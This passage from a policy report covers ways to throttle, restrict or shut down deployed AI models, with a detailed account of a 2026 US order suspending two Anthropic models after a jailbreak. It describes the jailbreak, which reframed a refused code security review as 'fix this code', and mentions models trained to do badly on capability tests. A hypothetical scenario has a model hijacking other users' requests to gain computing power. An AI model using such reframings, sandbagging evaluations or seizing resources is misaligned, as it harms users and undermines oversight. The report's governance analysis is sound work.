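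Companies are starting to commit to these techniques. Geman (2026) reported in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* that OpenAI would reduce electricity use at the US campuses it directly develops when extreme weather or other emergencies strain the grid.

Cutting power too abruptly can disturb the electrical grid. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) describes how data centres dropped 3 gigawatts of demand within seconds from PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. In July 2024, a sudden drop in demand of about 1.5 gigawatts in Northern Virginia pushed voltages above their normal range. Refusing all requests to a very large model could have a similar effect, because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. The operator could avoid this by giving the chips other work while lowering the power gradually.

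### The Texas law on large electricity users

Texas has gone beyond trials and now requires some of these cuts by law. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) applies to very large electricity users generally, with no special rules for AI. The sponsors' statement in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) describes the bill's aim as managing rapid growth in demand "to prevent reliability risks".

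The law provides for three kinds of reduction:

- Utilities must be able to cut off most users that connect to the high-voltage network after 2025 when the grid operator has to disconnect customers to protect the system.
- The grid operator must set up a service that pays users of at least 75 megawatts to reduce demand in an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.
- In an energy emergency, the grid operator can have certain large users with backup generators either run those generators or cut their demand.

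In the third case, a data centre that chooses its generators relieves the grid and keeps computing at full speed. A federal emergency order in October 2026 took a similar approach. It allowed an electricity distributor to direct large users to backup power, according to *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026). A safety rule that borrowed this language would need to limit computing itself, because a data centre with limited grid power could still run on its generators.

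The state's regulator has gone further in individual cases. In July 2026 it approved a 260-megawatt AI data centre beside a Texas wind farm, on condition that the site can cut its entire load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency. Construction Dive, a trade publication, reports that the order provides for disconnection by a physical breaker if necessary. A neighbouring data centre already had a similar duty, and the law firm White & Case puts the combined obligation at 525.5 megawatts. So a government can require an AI data centre to be able to stop within a set time. But this kind of order applies to everything running at the site, so it can't be used to limit a single model.

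### Dividing a company's computing power

Compute allocation in its other sense became a policy question in July 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In this kind of development, AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Limiting its computing power is one way to slow it.

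The following week, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposed specific numbers. Under its main allocation proposal, a leading company would have to devote at least 70% of its computing power to inference for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making its models more capable. The paper also describes a simpler version for an emergency, in which 100% would go to outside customers and the company would have to idle any chips it couldn't use for them. This would amount to a pause in frontier training.

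The 70% share lets companies keep earning money while they have less computing power for research. Outsiders would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and much of it is both, so AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the research they do with the safety share. A company that used this share for ordinary research would pay the full cost and then have to give its competitors the results.

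Requiring companies to publish everything may also lead them to keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the results less useful for the models that matter. The group suggests starting at about 5% of computing power, with exceptions for sensitive code, and raising the share once the arrangement works. Even then, it assumes that published safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5% of computing power would.

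AI Futures Project itself raises a more basic objection, that fixed shares slow progress at the wrong time. Most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak, but the group thinks the greatest danger comes later, when they are improving very fast. It would prefer limits based on each company's assessed risk, if competent assessors existed. Fixed shares are less precise but harder for a government to misuse, since they apply equally to every frontier company.

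Critics also ask whether slowing US companies would let China win. The group thinks the US leads by roughly four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. Much of the case for acting alone depends on that estimate. The US could also speed up again if China drew close. The group's members disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start now, but all of them would start once AI can fully automate software engineering.

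The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, prefers to decide what would trigger a change in compute allocation before setting any shares. Under its if-then proposal, experts would identify the kinds of automated research likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff from that research to serving customers, building applications, making models safer, or strengthening society's defences against AI-enabled attacks. The institute says current automation doesn't yet justify such a shift. For now, it wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines that include thresholds and a plan for moving resources while keeping the companies commercially viable.

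The institute's reasons are partly economic. Slower AI progress could delay growth and new medicines, so it wants measures that target only serious and irreversible harms and impose little burden if those harms never appear. It also wants to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage, slowing the spread of existing AI or creating a regulator that others could easily misuse. A fixed 5% limit on capabilities research would be poorly targeted, because it would restrict harmless projects along with dangerous ones. But waiting for a threshold has drawbacks too. The institute concedes that nobody knows how long policymakers would have to act if capabilities keep growing exponentially, and its plan depends on guidelines that don't exist yet.

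Both proposals treat serving customers as a comparatively safe use of chips. An order to throttle a deployed model is based on the opposite assumption about that model, so the two kinds of rule could conflict. Imagine a company with 100,000 chips, of which 70,000 serve customers, 25,000 do safety work and 5,000 do other research. If a regulator orders it to take 40% of its serving chips out of use, 42,000 remain. That is 42% of all its chips, or about 58% of those still working, so the company would break the 70% rule by obeying the order. Letting it move the other 28,000 chips to research would be worse for pacing. A law with both rules would have to let throttled chips sit idle, or serve a safer model, without counting them against the company.

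### How companies could get round each rule

More efficient software can undo any limit on hardware. If a company loses 40% of its chips but its software gets 1.67 times as much work out of each remaining chip, the model returns to its previous output. If efficiency doubled every year, that would take about nine months, so a hardware limit suits an emergency lasting days better than a restriction lasting years. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) makes the related point that a breakthrough in efficiency changes how much computing power an activity needs, so a company's allocation of computing power can shift even when its activities stay the same.

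Providers can get around a hardware limit more quickly by using smaller models. If a regulator cuts the hardware for one large model, its provider can send easy requests to a smaller one and keep the large model for hard ones, and customers would hardly notice. This defeats a rule meant to limit the volume of automated messages, because the small model can write them too. If the danger comes from abilities only the large model has, the riskiest requests may be among those it still handles.

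Companies can change their reported shares of computing power by relabelling how they use it. Chan and colleagues expect companies to have detailed records of their computing use, but warn that different companies may sort the same activities into different categories. AI Futures Project describes a more deliberate workaround, in which a company could sell inference to an outside firm that uses it to produce training data and then sells the data back. The company's records would show the chips as serving a customer. The group would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' records, though both bans would have a real commercial cost. Companies could also stockpile training data before a pause began.

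A percentage limit doesn't cap the absolute amount of compute. Under a 5% limit, a company that doubles its chips can also use twice as many for research.

| Rule | What can defeat it |
|---|---|
| Fewer chips for one model | More efficient software, or a smaller model that takes the easy requests |
| Less power for a data centre | Better scheduling, backup generators, or moving work to another site |
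| Less reasoning for each answer | Splitting a problem across requests, or making repeated attempts |
| Minimum share for outside customers | Contractors that produce training data, or growth in the total number of chips |
| Minimum share for published safety research | Research that also makes models more capable |
| A shift of resources at a risk threshold | Models trained to do badly on the tests that measure the threshold |

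AI Futures Project considers the last of these detectable, for instance by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks to see what it can really do. Like most of the remedies, this requires outsiders to have access to the company's internal information. Chan and colleagues rate data on computing use as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and research productivity to competitors.

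## User access: deciding who is slowed or cut off

A user access restriction applies only to certain people, accounts or organisations, whereas a hardware cut affects everyone who uses a model. The restriction can therefore stop a suspected attacker without cutting off a hospital. But the provider has to be able to tell the attacker from the hospital, and it often knows little about a user beyond an email address and a payment method. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off some users of two of its models, and Anthropic cut off all users of both because it couldn't tell which ones the order covered.

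### Five ways to choose users

A blocklist admits everyone except the users on it, so the provider only has to recognise those users, for example by their account, payment card or the country they connect from. Anthropic bars people in China from its services this way. Blocklists take little work to run and affect few people, but a banned user can come back under another name. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities.

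An allowlist limits access to users the provider has approved. Checking each user first is slow, but an outsider can't get in by opening a new account. Anthropic chose this method in April 2026 for Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws for wide release. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access by early June through an invitation-only programme called Project Glasswing.

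Usage tiers sort users into levels with different limits or abilities. A provider can assign commercial tiers from billing history alone, but for safety tiers it needs evidence of who the user is and what the work is for. OpenAI runs two safety tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for people who defend computer systems. According to OpenAI's support pages, approved Blue users get fewer refusals of security requests from GPT-6 Sol, but only Red users get fewer refusals from the stronger GPT-6 Astra. Tiers could also control speed. In an emergency, a provider could leave verified customers at their normal rate and cut everyone else's to a tenth.

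A provider can cap the number of users just by counting them, though it still has to know when two accounts belong to the same person. The Decoder reported that about 50 organisations had Mythos in spring 2026, and that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add roughly 70 more. Officials were worried about security, but also that Anthropic was short of chips and that new users would slow the government's own access. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The number of organisations is also a poor measure of how much a model is used, since one might have five users and another fifty thousand.

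The last method restricts accounts by their pattern of use, such as repeated attempts to get help with a break-in. It requires some record of what the user has asked, but not the user's name. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes reviewing an account's other conversations after one is flagged. A single question about a software flaw looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender, but a longer history can help tell them apart.

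Such records conflict with promises of privacy. OpenAI has agreed not to keep some business customers' prompts or the model's answers. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* describes a system, still in preview, that looks for patterns across those customers' requests without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic instead required all customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

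### Users who come through another company

Providers mostly rely on documents to confirm who someone is. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic makes these checks only in a few situations, such as when someone wants to use certain capabilities. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes similar checks and adds that one person can verify only one account or organisation. If a provider set its rate limits per verified person, opening more accounts would no longer multiply a user's allowance.

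But all this identifies only the account holder, which may be a software company whose product sends requests for thousands of its own customers. The provider sees the company's access key and the text of each request, but may not know who typed it. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that foreign nationals could reach a restricted model through internal tools, sales platforms or automated agents without logging in to it. The firm advised businesses to work out which of their staff and contractors had direct or indirect access. Only the businesses could do this, because Anthropic had no relationship with those people.

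When a cloud company such as AWS resells a model, the developer generally can't see the prompts. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company may restrict its most permissive security models on other companies' platforms, where it knows less about who is using them and why. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires customers to send requests from approved network addresses, which confirms the organisation sending a request but not the individual employee.

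| Restriction | What the provider must know | What it may miss behind another company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Whether a user matches a banned person, firm or place | The user's name and location |
| Allowlist | Who each approved user is | People whom an approved firm lets in |
| Usage tier | Identity, and the purpose of the work | The purpose of each end user |
| Cap on users | Which accounts belong to the same user | How many people share one account |
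| Pattern of use | What an account has done over time | Which requests came from the same person |

### The June 2026 suspension

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including one that passed risky requests to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for Glasswing partners.

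Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past some of its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of June 11, and that at least five other companies had called by the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to the Treasury Secretary, according to Fortune (2026).

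On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without describing the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Without a licence, the company could no longer export either model to any country or give a foreign national access to it, even inside the US. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) republished. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

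Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Nationality is unusually hard for a provider to check. Anthropic already blocked users in countries hostile to the US, but blocking by location would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the US, such as a French engineer in Ohio. Even checking passports might not have been enough, because the export rules don't count lawful residents of the US as foreign nationals, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. A French passport can't show whether its holder lives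 there lawfully, and a driver's licence generally doesn't show citizenship. Anthropic would have needed at least two facts about each user, and it said Fable reached hundreds of millions of people. Slowing unverified users would not have been enough either, since a single request from a foreign national could have broken the order.

A partial restriction therefore depends on information that the provider collected before the emergency. A provider that has already sorted its users can act quickly. OpenAI says a customer's change to a project's Daybreak access takes up to about 15 minutes to spread through its systems. Without that information, a company ordered to exclude some users must either break the order or shut down the model.

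The models came back in stages.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public, except in countries Anthropic blocks | Invited Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | US organisations on a government-approved list |
| July 1 | The public again | The approved organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

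The government made the first step possible by changing what Anthropic had to check. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes Lutnick's letter of June 26, which allowed access for the organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic now only had to check whether a customer was on the list, not nationality. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, and Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time.

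Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

Fable returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The dispute over who could use Fable ended with a limit on what it would do for every user. Until July 7, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable, and after that they had to use paid credits. Anthropic gave no safety reason for this limit on usage.

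### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable, and Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents this government account alongside Anthropic's. Lutnick's letter gave a different reason, citing an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

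Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. The company said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

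Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's research at Anthropic's request and found the government's response out of proportion. By her account, reported by the think tank CEPA, Fable refused when the researchers asked it to review code for security problems, so they asked it to "fix this code" instead. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

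The public evidence about this particular jailbreak favours Anthropic, although most of it comes from Anthropic or from people it showed the research to. The government may have had a broader worry. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos, and a small gap in them could have indicated larger ones. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he identified the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

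Whichever account is right, nationality was a poor guide to who posed a danger. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal in the US, who would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to carry out the order as written. The order made more sense as a measure against foreign intelligence services, but their staff could presumably borrow or steal an American's account.

### Is using a model an export?

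Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never issued one this broad. Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but applied it to foreign nationals from every country. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

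The order's legality depends largely on whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein finds this rule easiest to apply to a model's weights. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected only some of Anthropic's employees.

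The government could extend the argument to users in two ways. First, the rules define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and didn't mention particular answers. Second, the government could say that a user who collects enough answers can train a copy of the model, which makes access almost as good as possession. The journal replies that engineers can sometimes work out an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the US as an export.

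Congress seems to have had doubts too. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing controls clearly covered it. After the order, members of Congress wrote to Commerce to ask whether it had followed the consultation and notice process for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler answered in July that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

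Rozenshtein considers the government's legal theory plausible on its face, while the Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain. Both describe it as weakest when applied to people who only send prompts and read the answers, by far the largest group to lose access.

### GPT-5.6 and release by invitation

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials were concerned because the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos.

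The preview began on June 26 with around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) write in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI proposed names and the government responded. The White House cleared a wider launch after technical tests and talks with the company, and OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9.

OpenAI used an allowlist from the start, so it avoided the main problem of the Anthropic case. It had to identify 20 organisations rather than sort through an enormous number of existing users, and nobody lost a tool they had already built into their work. The example is therefore little help in working out how to restrict a model that is already in wide use, because a developer can't go back and release it slowly after a danger appears.

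Critics objected to how the government chose the users. It published no criteria and offered no appeal, so a company left off the list couldn't find out why or challenge the decision. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said the arrangement shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders and foreign partners, among others. But vetted access has continued. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, members of its Daybreak programme got it first, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

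### What identity checks cost

If a targeted restriction needs identity checks in advance, providers have to collect identity data from many people who will never do anything wrong. Both Anthropic and OpenAI use a company called Persona to check documents. Anthropic says that Persona holds the ID images and selfies, and that Anthropic neither copies them nor trains models on them. The images are still gathered at a supplier that other companies also use. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about sensitive identity data building up at such vendors.

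Verification checks also go wrong. In late 2026 OpenAI found a fault in its verification process and removed access from the Daybreak Blue users affected. It apologised and invited them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. If a check wrongly rejected 1% of honest users, it would turn away 100 people from a programme of 10,000, few enough for staff to review by hand, but a million from a service with 100 million users.

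Someone else may later use an account whose owner passed an ID check. OpenAI therefore requires individual Daybreak members to sign in with a physical security key. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the ID check links a real person to an account, and the key makes that account harder to steal. Neither step shows what the person intends to do, so a provider still has to watch how verified users behave.

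Access limits affect foreign users more. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI accepts identity documents only from countries on its list. After the June order, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. On security, CEPA points out that many Chinese models have fewer safeguards than Fable and are beyond the reach of US export controls. Foreign users who lose access to an American model may switch to one of these.

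Defenders benefit most from vetted access and are hurt most when it fails. Many were already running into frequent refusals from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and programmes such as Daybreak exist partly to fix that. Companies in the Mythos preview were using it to find flaws and test their defences when the suspension interrupted them, a security consultant told Bloomberg Government. The suspension did not affect attackers who relied on other tools.

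Identity checks are easiest to justify for the small group of users who want unusually dangerous abilities. A security team that wants a model to analyse malicious software can reasonably be asked to prove its identity and show which systems it is responsible for. Asking the same of everyone who wants help with an email would expose far more personal data and improve safety much less. For the general public, a provider can act on patterns of use or lower the rate limits on new accounts, neither of which requires proof of identity.

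## How throttling differs from an emergency shutdown

A throttled model still runs, though perhaps more slowly or for fewer people. An emergency shutdown stops all of a model's inference at once in response to danger. A provider also has several options between the two, and can go beyond a shutdown by destroying the model.

### From a slower model to no model

Throttling limits how much a model does and for whom, while a capability restriction limits what it can do, for example by blocking questions about viruses. Fallback moves work to an earlier model, another system or people. In a suspension, the provider temporarily stops serving customers but can keep running the model for its own tests. A shutdown ends those tests too. Destruction deletes the weights, so the provider would have to retrain the model to get it back.

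| Step | What keeps running | Who feels it | Speed | Ease of reversal | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | The model, at lower volume or for fewer users | Heavy users, or a chosen group | Seconds to minutes | Easy: raise the limit | Signs of unusual use |
| Capability restriction | Everything except the blocked ability | People who need that ability, and some whose requests look similar | Minutes with an existing filter, days or weeks with a new one | Fairly easy | Signs that one ability is dangerous |
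| Fallback | A substitute, usually weaker | Users whose work moves | Immediate if arranged in advance | Easy, but work done meanwhile may need checking | The same as for the restriction that triggers it |
| Suspension | At most the provider's own use | All customers | Minutes to hours | Technically easy, but approval may take weeks | A serious danger that narrower steps can't contain |
| Shutdown | Nothing | Everyone, including the provider's staff | Seconds if someone cuts the power | Slower: restart the system and show that it is safe | A severe and urgent danger, even if its cause is unclear |
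| Destruction | Nothing | Everyone, permanently | Slow, because every copy has to go | Impossible without retraining | Near certainty that no repair will work |

The speeds and evidence levels are rough, because they depend on how well the provider has prepared. The steps also don't always become more disruptive as they go up. For example, a 90% throttle on every customer disrupts far more people than a filter on virology questions.

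Suspension and shutdown differ most when the danger comes from the model itself. Suspending customers' access ends misuse by criminals, but an agent that has gone wrong inside the company's own systems keeps running.

There is no agreed way to decide how much to restrict a model based on the evidence. After the June 2026 suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (no added risk) to CJS-4 (critical). Reviewers score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily it leads to an attack and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. But the scale doesn't assign a response to each level. CNAS (2026), a US think tank,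 wants the government to set up a standing process for judging severity and deciding how strongly to respond.

### The 2023 toolkit

The idea of a graded set of responses goes back to September 2023, when O'Brien and colleagues published *Deployment corrections* at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A deployment correction is any restriction a developer places on a model after release in response to a risk or incident. *Deployment corrections* takes much of its list of these restrictions from an earlier paper by Shevlane and others, and combines the list with a cybersecurity procedure in which a company prepares, monitors, acts and then recovers.

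They sorted the corrections into five categories:

- **User-based restrictions** block particular people or groups, or admit only approved ones.
- **Access frequency limits** cap how much people can use the model.
- **Capability or feature restrictions** include filtering answers and shortening the text a model can consider at once.
- **Use case restrictions** ban high-stakes applications or limit the tools a model can use.
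- **Shutdown** covers withdrawal from the market, cutting the power, destroying the model, and a ban on bringing it back until independent reviewers approve.

A developer can set four kinds of frequency limit, which cap the number of function calls a model makes to other software, prompts it receives, end users it has, or applications built on it. Capping function calls comes closest to limiting what an agent does, while capping users or applications limits how widely the model is used.

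Some capability restrictions could also stop long tasks. In the earlier 20-step agent task, the ninth request is 21,000 tokens long. That request would no longer fit if the provider shortened the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, to 20,000 tokens. The agent would have to discard part of its record or stop, even with no limit on its speed.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the toolkit on invented scenarios. In the first, a company raises its hourly cap on prompts, and agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour become practical. Some of them run a campaign to destabilise a small country, and others steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company brings back the old cap for everyone except safety-critical customers it has already approved, such as emergency services. It contacts other safety-critical customers to discuss backup systems. Several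 months later, after finding the attackers, it lifts the cap.

In the second scenario, the weights of another company's powerful model leak. People use the leaked model to write prompts that defeat the filters on "Model C", which starts giving out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. Model C's developer considers keeping approved customers online, the exemption that made the response in the first scenario bearable. But attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts, so the developer withdraws Model C completely.

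In a third scenario, a model starts hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power for its own task. An automatic rule cuts off everyone except essential users. This gives the security team time to investigate but doesn't stop the model, and about 15% of essential users' requests still get unrelated answers. The company's senior executives are asleep, so the team's leader orders a full shutdown.

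### What became of the idea

Later work kept the five categories. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes them as a spectrum of measures that developers can combine, supported by thresholds and continuous logging. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls for more technical research because the original paper dealt mainly with how companies should organise their response. *Open Problems* also warns that researchers may be unable to repeat earlier experiments if a model is shut down or altered.

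Companies have adopted parts of the approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy from the chipmaker NVIDIA that provides for reducing access to a model, returning to an earlier version or withdrawing it, and for regular safety drills. But *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still recommended that organisations develop incident playbooks. Its suggested measures for AI providers include revoking access, restricting agents and rolling back to a version known to be safe.

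There is little evidence on how well such measures work. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries on AI incidents from media reports and classified the responses in 6,893 of them. They had to add a category for corrective and restrictive actions to an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk. Their data cover reported responses, but don't show whether organisations carried them out or whether they reduced harm.

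### What breaks when a model disappears

Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days. Few customers had time to build anything on either. O'Brien and colleagues expected later withdrawals to be harder, because more people would depend on the models and use them for more sensitive work. They warned that a shutdown in some industries could cause deaths or serious economic harm.

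The damage from a shutdown depends on what the model was doing. If a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes, doctors can go back to reading the notes themselves, but they will see fewer patients that day. If an electricity utility uses a model to sort fault reports, the power stays on while the reports pile up, but losing a model that helps to operate the network could cause an outage. If a software company uses a model to check every new version of a program for security flaws, it must either stop releases or release the program unchecked, and an unchecked release is easy to miss.

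O'Brien and colleagues want developers and customers to agree in advance on a fallback, such as a previous model, ordinary software or human operators, and to write it into their contracts. They also suggest exempting emergencies from uptime guarantees, so that a company isn't under pressure to restore a dangerous model. For some uses, such as decisions to launch nuclear weapons, they think it may be safer to limit the model's role from the start than to rely on a fallback.

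To use a fallback, the customer's software has to detect the failure, send the work to the fallback and later switch back. The fallback also needs enough capacity. Suppose a new model receives 60 requests a second, and an older one receives 40 and can handle 60. If the provider suspends the new model and redirects all its requests, the older one receives 100 a second and its queue grows without limit. If the provider instead throttles the new model and redirects only 10 requests a second, the older one receives 50, which it can handle.

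In other cases, throttling can do more damage than a shutdown. Suppose an emergency call centre uses a model to summarise what callers say. At 50 tokens a second, a 200-token summary takes four seconds, but at a tenth of that speed it takes 40. If the software waits 30 seconds before switching to a backup, every call loses half a minute. After a shutdown, the gateway could return an error at once, and the software could switch in under a second. The provider could avoid the longer delay by exempting the call centre from throttling or telling it to switch immediately.

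### How Fable 5 hands requests to an older model

Claude Fable 5 is an example of a capability restriction combined with fallback. When Anthropic launched it in June 2026, classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered flagged requests instead. According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

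Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current process in its apps. When a classifier blocks a request, the app runs the same request on an Opus model, shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Opus 5 handles flagged biology requests, and Opus 4.8 handles those about offensive cybersecurity. The app does not rerun requests that try to extract the model's reasoning on another model. If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation.

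The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an agent could lose access to Fable partway through a task because of a web page it opened.

Businesses that connect their own software to Fable get no fallback unless they set it up. Until they do, a blocked request returns code 200, the standard web code for success, and the reason for stopping appears inside the response. A program that checks only for error codes could treat the refusal as a finished answer.

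A provider can relax a restriction in stages, which it can't easily do with a shutdown. Broad filters also catch harmless questions, and at launch Anthropic accepted some false alarms so that it could release Fable sooner. It updated the biology classifier in August 2026 and says healthcare professionals can now get more help from Fable with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

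The substitute may also behave worse than the model it replaces. For the *System Card* (2026) of Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran about 720 simulated investigations with its safeguards and fallbacks switched on. Falling back to older models made behaviour slightly worse on several measures, because those models were less aligned (less reliable in acting as Anthropic intends). Anthropic uses them because they are also less capable of giving dangerous help.

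When Fable returned after the June 2026 suspension, Anthropic used the same fallback for requests that its new classifier blocked, sending them to Opus 4.8.

### Cases near the boundary

A rate limit of zero for every customer is a suspension, whatever an order calls it, but not necessarily a shutdown. The gateway rejects new requests, while those it has already accepted can finish, and the company's staff may be able to reach the model another way. The weights can also stay loaded on the chips, so service can resume when someone raises the limit.

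A milder throttle can still have the same effect as a suspension for some customers. A bank that has to screen each payment within two seconds, for example, can't use a model that takes ten.

For an agent, the timing of a restriction can matter more than its type. Suppose an agent opens a gap in a company's firewall to install an update and is supposed to close it afterwards. If the agent is throttled or shut down between the two actions, the gap stays open. A throttled agent may eventually resume and close it, while after a shutdown someone else has to. But an agent that resumes an hour later may also act on old information, such as a price that has changed or a permission that a manager has withdrawn. Customers can reduce both risks by having software that doesn't depend on the model close the gap after a set time.

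If thieves have copied a model's weights, none of these steps can stop the copy, just as a developer can't slow a model that people have downloaded. Deleting the original could even make the defenders' job harder. In the second scenario from 2023, the developer of Model C obtains the leaked model and uses it to train better defences.

### Making answers worse without notice

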